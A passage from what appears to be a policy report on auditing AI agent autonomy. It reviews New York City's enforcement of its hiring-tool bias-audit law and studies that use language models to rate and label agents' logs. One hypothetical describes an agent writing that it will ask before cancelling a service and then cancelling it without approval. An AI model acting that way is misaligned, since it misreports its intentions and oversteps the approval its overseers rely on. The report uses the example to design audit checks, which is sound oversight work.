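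Assessors could also rely on different evidence. An employer's written policy might give the score a weight of 30%, while its records show that managers hired the top-scoring applicant for 48 of the last 50 jobs. An assessor with the policy would probably say that the law doesn't apply, and one with the records might say that it does. But the managers might have chosen the same people without seeing the scores. The employer could test this by hiding the scores from managers for a random sample of vacancies.

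DCWP's definition doesn't specify what evidence establishes the weight. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds similar gaps in the rules for the bias audit itself. Those rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

### One problem or 17

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a report on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that all 32 companies had published bias audits, and that DCWP found the companies through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals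 increased risk for employers* (2026) confirms that DCWP found one issue and the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

These are counts of problems, not of companies, so they don't give a rate of agreement, but they do allow a rough range. If each of the 17 problems was at a different company, and one of those was the company where the city found a problem, the two reviews agreed about 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa would be about 0.06. If the 17 problems were at just five companies, including the one where the city found a problem, the reviews agreed about 28 companies, or 88%. Kappa would still be only 0.30, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

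The figures also don't show that the state auditors were right about all 17. They called the problems potential violations, and DCWP has declined to investigate them all fully. The second review also wasn't independent of the first, as it would be in a study of raters. The state auditors were examining the city's evaluation, so they probably knew its results, and their job was to look for weaknesses in it. That could have made them more thorough, or more inclined to call a doubtful case a problem.

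### Why the reviews differed

All 32 companies had already published audits. The state's 17 findings concerned the quality of those audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting, so the gap between the reviews was not a disagreement about how autonomous the tools were. The next table lists these subjects alongside DCWP's rule. Its last column is an inference about what a reviewer would have to examine.

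| Subject of the findings | What the rule requires | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | Rates and impact ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | The published tables, and time to recalculate them |
| Auditor independence | No role in developing or using the tool, and no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor | Information about the auditor's business, which the summary may not contain |
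| Data and methods | Data from real use of the tool, or an explanation of why the auditor used test data | The published explanation, and perhaps the employer's records |
| Public posting | A clear and conspicuous summary on the employment section of the website, with the audit's date | The website itself |

The Comptroller mainly blamed the city's procedure. According to DLA Piper, the report said the reviews were inadequate because DCWP did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also interprets the gap as a sign that the city's review criteria were weak and that it checked too few of the law's requirements.

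Lack of expertise may have contributed. Mayuga (2025), then head of DCWP, told a City Council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill this gap. But it takes little expertise to notice that a summary has no date, and it is unclear how many of the 17 problems were that simple. National Law Review mentions a separate finding that DCWP underused the technology office when deciding whether tools fell within the law. That finding concerns the scope test, but the underuse did not cause the difference between one and 17.

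None of these accounts attributes the gap to different readings of the law. But the two sides probably examined different evidence, even if both started from the same web pages. The Comptroller recommended that DCWP make more use of interviews, tool demonstrations and document reviews, which suggests that DCWP had relied largely on what employers published.

Two reviewers can also get different evidence from the same page if they run different checks. In DCWP's own example of a bias audit, two tables disagree. One lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, for a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 0.97. The other divides the group by sex, and its rows add up to only 395 applicants and 172 selected, which would give a rate of 44% and a ratio of 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the gap, because the first table has only 13 more applicants but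 32 more selections. A reviewer who redid every division would still pass this audit, because the mismatch appears only after adding up the second table's rows and comparing the totals with the first.

The Enforcement Workbook might have led the city's staff to do more of these checks, but it can't help reviewers agree if they don't use it, just as some CVSS evaluators didn't use their official guidance. For audits of agents, a regulator could require assessors to submit a completed worksheet with every score. A second assessor who disagreed could then see whether the first had interpreted the logs differently or never checked them.

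### Employers with nothing to review

Most employers in the city had published nothing that officials could review this way. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, or have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping an unflattering audit private. The students could have missed a report that was hard to find on a website, and an employer may lawfully send its notices by email or post.

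Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Investigators can count the employers that have visibly complied, but they can't treat the rest as violators without knowing how each one hires. Two reviewers could agree on which employers had published an audit and still report different numbers of violations. One would report 373 if they assumed that every missing audit was a violation, and the other would report none if they assumed that the law didn't apply to any of those employers.

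Employers' discretion may also distort the published results. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may perform that well, but employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, or to keep their audits private.

A law on agenticness would have the same problem if companies scored their own agents and reported only those above the cut-off. The regulator could send two assessors to every company that reported and find that they agreed closely, but they would never test the agents that companies had scored just below the cut-off. To find those, the regulator could require a short filing with the score and evidence for every agent, and have assessors rescore a random sample of the exempt ones.

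### The city's response

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP agreed to consult the technology office, strengthen its reviews of bias audits, monitor whether employers renew the audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up processes for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also refused to investigate in full all the potential violations the state had identified, though it left open the possibility of reviewing some.

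DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. The low number of complaints is weak support for that view. DLA Piper reports that when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Job applicants also rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score, which makes it hard for them to complain.

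Sources disagree about whether DCWP may look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's report treats proactive enforcement as permitted, though rarely used.

DCWP has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. The division could supply the technical help that the Comptroller found lacking, although WilmerHale does not say that the division will review bias audits.

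On 1 October, DCWP and two other city agencies issued a joint policy statement on AI. Its main principle, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), is that a company that breaks the law is still responsible even if it relied on an algorithm or AI. That makes it harder for an employer to blame its software for discrimination, but it doesn't help decide whether a score counted for more than an interview. In August, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered employers only the 2023 rule and answers to common questions. As of late November, DCWP does not appear to have announced a case under Local Law 144 from its new campaign or published a new review of the 32 companies.

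## Language models as raters of agent autonomy

City and state officials in New York reviewed published bias audits by hand and covered only 32 companies. A regulator responsible for thousands of AI agents could instead have a language model read each agent's records and score them against a rubric. Several research teams already use models to label what agents do and have compared the labels with people's, but far fewer have had a model rate autonomy.

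### How a model scores an agent

The model receives a prompt with the rubric, any anchoring examples and the rules for doubtful cases, followed by the item to score, such as a system's description, code or logs. For the cloud-bill agent, the prompt might include the three-level scale for directness of impact and last quarter's log, and ask for a score of 1, 2 or 3 with the log entries that support it. A program then sends the same prompt with the next agent's log. If the item is code, the model could check flags such as `human_input_mode` from the AutoGen pilot.

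Models can label far more items than people can, because each extra item takes little work. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, used a model to label 1,845 logs, from five agents on 369 tasks each. Two researchers labeled 185 of them.

Gao, Sun and colleagues built a labeling tool with two features that an audit could copy (*How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, 2026). The tool attaches a verbatim quote from the log to every label, so a person can check the label without rereading the log. The model can also consult a library of ambiguous passages that people have already labeled, with the rule behind each decision. The library works much like anchoring examples.

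An agent's log often includes both what the agent did and what it wrote about its plans. If the cloud-bill agent writes "I will ask before cancelling anything" and then cancels a service without asking, a model that relies on that statement would score directness too low, so the prompt should include an instruction to rely on the recorded actions.

### Models that rate autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions between people and agents, drawn from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the public interface other developers use to access its Claude models. *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild*, a third-party summary, says the company scored the risk and autonomy of agents' actions from 1 to 10 and grouped similar actions into clusters. MarketNews, which reposted the captions of Anthropic's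 charts, describes the scores as Claude's estimates. Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy.

These scores rate autonomy, but a regulator could not use them to decide whether a duty applies to a particular company. A cluster's average shows how much autonomy agents typically have in one kind of work, and the cloud-bill agent could be well above or below that average. The scores also apply to individual tool calls, such as a request to cancel one service. A single call can show something about directness of impact, but goal persistence is only visible over many calls.

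Claude was also rating the actions of agents that run on Claude. That doesn't mean the scores are too low, but a regulator would want people, or another company's model, to score a sample of the same calls independently. A huge sample can't replace this check, because if a model consistently overrates one kind of session, rating more sessions won't correct the error. One caption gives a margin of error below 0.9% for a chart based on 500,000 Claude Code sessions, but that margin covers only random variation in which sessions were sampled.

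Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, did compare models with people on an autonomy scale. They asked 448 Microsoft developers what they wanted AI to do in their work and what they did not want it to do. Three language models then sorted 1,535 answers, one for each task a developer described, into five levels:

| Level | What the developer would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI takes no part in the task |
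| 2 | AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work |
| 3 | AI does the work, but it takes effect only when the developer approves it |
| 4 | AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto |
| 5 | AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must approve each action, which is also central to directness of impact. But the study rated how much autonomy developers would accept rather than how much any system has.

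The models applied a fixed sequence of tests to each answer, starting with the least autonomy, and stopped at the first one that fitted. Each test was based on certain kinds of phrase, such as a refusal or a demand for approval. One developer was happy for AI to take over code review but added that it "would require mandatory human post-review". The test for required approval comes before the tests for independent action, so this answer was rated 3. The models could place an answer on the boundary between two levels if it fell between them, and did so for about 8% of answers.

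The three models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each assigned labels without access to the others' labels, and a label was accepted if at least two models assigned it. Two researchers then independently recoded the answers in a random sample of 67 response sets. Weighted kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each researcher and the models' majority label.

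These are some of the highest figures for any autonomy scale, and the models did about as well as a second person. But the task was unusually easy. Everyone read the same few sentences and applied the same explicit rules, and quadratic weights penalise one-level differences only lightly. The raters only had to judge whether a developer had asked for an approval step, whereas an auditor would have to check whether the cloud-bill agent's step was switched on. The figures also compare people with the council's majority label, so they don't show how often the three models disagreed. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a level from a brief answer is imperfect, and two raters who apply the same phrase list can agree on a level the developer didn't mean.

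### Models that label behaviour

In the other studies, models labeled what agents did but did not rate how autonomous the agents were. The results still show how well models read agents' logs, a skill they would need to rate autonomy from logs.

Gao and colleagues sort behaviour into 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories. If a coding agent writes "Let's submit the changes", the action is "executing", the sub-action is "terminating", and the detailed category is ending the run with a submission. Three models from different companies independently labelled the same ten logs. The next table compares how well the models agreed with each other, how well people agreed with each other, and how well each model agreed with a person.

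| Level of detail | Three models (Fleiss' kappa) | One model and a person (Cohen's kappa) | Two people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 120 detailed categories | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.27 |

For broad actions, agreement is fairly good between two people, between two models, and between a person and a model. For detailed categories, models agree with each other far more than people do, but no model agrees with a person much more than another person would.

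One explanation is that people can't keep 120 definitions in mind, while a model can compare each passage with all of them. In that case, the models may be the better raters. Another is that the models share habits of interpretation that people don't. The kappas are consistent with both explanations. To test them, an expert panel could label passages that the models labeled identically but people did not, without seeing the existing labels.

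The columns also come from different samples, with 523 passages for the models, 90 for the two people, and only 36 for the comparison of models with a person. All three models had selected each of the 523 passages for labeling, so their kappas leave out disagreements about which passages describe a behaviour.

Human raters' agreement on tidy descriptions may not carry over to logs. Before working with logs, two of the authors discussed 30 sentences from research papers to clarify the definitions, much as in a calibration session, and then independently labeled 20 new ones. Kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. On passages from agents' logs, kappa was similar for actions but only 0.44 for sub-actions. The first two kappas are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 sentences.

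Totals varied less between models than individual labels did. When the models ranked the ten actions by how often an agent performed them, the rankings of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.88. Models could therefore be good enough to monitor how a type of agent changes over time, even if their labels for single passages are too unreliable to decide a case. Gao and colleagues, however, think the evidence so far supports only comparisons of broad actions.

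### A model that reports too many failures

Li and colleagues had a model check logs for five kinds of failure that an agent had not resolved by the end of a task. Two AI researchers labeled 185 of the same logs under the same written rules, without seeing the model's labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the kinds of failure and for whether a log contained any of the five.

| What the rater looked for | Two researchers | Model and researcher 1 | Model and researcher 2 |
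|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats an action that isn't working | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The agent notices a problem, but its response doesn't fix it | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| The agent stops without evidence that the task is complete | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Any of the five failures | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Raters agreed most about repetition, which has a narrow definition. The log must show that the first attempt made no progress, and the agent must try essentially the same thing again without new information. Repetition is related to goal persistence but doesn't measure it. If the cloud-bill agent were refused a cancellation and switched to negotiating a discount, it would not get the repetition label, although a high persistence score describes trying another approach in this way.

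The model reported more failures than either researcher. The published percentages imply that it reported at least one failure in 121 of the 185 logs, compared with 93 for the first researcher and 98 for the second. The gap was proportionally wider for ineffective responses to a problem, which the model reported in 78 logs and the researchers in 52 and 34. The models that answered SSVC's questions about software vulnerabilities also tended to overstate risk. If models overstated autonomy in the same way and nobody checked their scores, some companies would face duties that human assessors would not have imposed.

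The model probably applied a different standard from the two researchers, whose totals for any failure were close to each other and well below the model's. The model's higher total doesn't prove that it was wrong, since a model may detect failures that a person misses when tired after reading many logs.

### Two models and a human referee

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find failures in agents' attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, online shopping and travel planning. Each model marked where a failure happened, chose its type from a list, and labeled it "core" if it seriously damaged the result. If either model labeled a failure core, a human expert resolved any disagreement between them.

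Kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks. Even these figures are favourable, because they cover only failures that both models labelled core and placed in roughly the same part of the log. If two models found entirely different failures, kappa would not include that disagreement.

Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest kappas to more complex lists of failure types, but list length doesn't explain them. Those two tasks had six and nine types, while the task with the second-highest kappa, 0.53, had 15. The boundaries between types may matter more than the number of types. In the text adventures, for example, one type is for agents that never try the right action, and another is for agents that try it at the wrong time.

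In a separate check in the same study, Claude and a human annotator each judged 180 cases on whether an agent had avoided repeating an earlier mistake. They agreed on 132, or 73%. Huang and colleagues used those 132 judgments as the correct answers for testing an automatic rule, which matched 82% of them. The 48 disputed cases were probably harder, so the rule might have done worse on the full set. A regulator couldn't leave disputed cases out of an audit, because the companies concerned would still need a result.

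### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

Two people who independently give the same score are unlikely to both be wrong if they tend to make different mistakes. Language models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text and went through similar training. Choudhuri and colleagues chose models from three companies, arguing that agreement within one family of models is weaker evidence because shared data and training objectives could produce shared errors. This should help, though the companies' training data probably overlap too.

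A calculation shows how misleading shared errors can be. Suppose each rater judges whether systems fall above a cut-off and is wrong about 20% of them. In the first column below, the raters' errors are independent. In the second, all the raters misjudge the same 15% of systems and make their remaining errors independently.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's error rate | 20% | 20% |
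| How often two raters agree | 68% | 91% |
| How often they are wrong when they agree | 6% | 17% |
| How often a majority of three is wrong | 10% | 16% |
| Systems still wrong after an expert correctly settles every split between two raters | 4% | 15% |

The raters in the second column are no more accurate than those in the first, but they look far more reliable, and their agreed scores are almost three times as likely to be wrong. Taking a majority vote halves the error rate if errors are independent, but reduces it only from 20% to 16% if most errors are shared. These percentages are invented, and we don't yet know how many errors real models share when they rate autonomy. Finding out would require testing the models on systems whose correct scores are known, because agreement figures count a shared error as a match.

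Human assessors also share errors, for example when two of them trust the same inaccurate manual. But a regulator can choose assessors with different training and employers, or have one read the code and another read the logs. A regulator choosing models has only a handful of companies to pick from, and a weakness in one popular model could affect every audit that uses it.

Agreement between repeated runs of a single model is even weaker evidence. Ten runs with the same prompt are like asking one assessor the same question ten times. If the settings remove all randomness, the ten sets of scores will be identical and kappa will be 1, however bad the scores are. Averaging repeated runs does reduce random variation, and the spread between them helps identify cases that need a human assessor, such as when the model gives the cloud-bill agent a 2 for persistence in six runs and a 3 in four. But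 a model that gives a 3 in all ten runs may still be misreading the rubric.

### Dividing the work

Models could still save assessors time by doing part of the job. A model that reports too many failures can be useful for screening logs, because people then check the ones it flags. In the LocalLSTC sample, people who read only the 121 flagged logs would have skipped the other 64, about a third of the total. They would have missed three of the 93 logs in which the first researcher found a failure, or five of the 98 in which the second did.

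This works less well when what people are looking for is rare. About half of those logs contained a failure. If only 5% did, and the model made errors at the same rates measured against the first researcher, it would flag about 37% of all logs, and roughly seven in eight of its flags would be false alarms. People could still skip most of the reading, but they might start dismissing flags without checking them properly.

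A model can also act as a second rater alongside a human assessor. Both score the agent from the same evidence, and a second person decides the cases in which they differ. A person and a model probably share fewer errors than two models do, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the score is right. The assessor should finish scoring before seeing the model's score, unlike the reviewers in appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of start-ups, who started from the models' answers.

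Whichever arrangement a regulator chooses, people should also check some cases in which the raters agree. In BenchTrace, the expert resolved conflicts between the two models, so an error that both made could pass unnoticed. Both models also started from the same rule-generated draft, which could lead them to the same mistake. A small random check can reveal a serious problem. If 17% of the matching scores were wrong, as in the invented example, a check of 30 would find at least one error more than 99% of the time. Detecting an error rate of 1% or 2% would take hundreds of cases.

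Agents close to a cut-off would need a human assessor even if every model agreed. The quotes supporting each score would help here. For example, if the model gave the cloud-bill agent a 3 for directness and quoted a cancellation that nobody approved, an assessor could find the entry in the log within a minute, and the company could dispute it on appeal.

A regulator would also have to control which model it uses. Companies update and withdraw commercial models, and a new version may score the same log differently. An agent could then cross the cut-off even though neither the agent nor the rubric had changed. The regulator could use one version for each audit year and, before switching, test the new version on a set of agents that human assessors had already scored.
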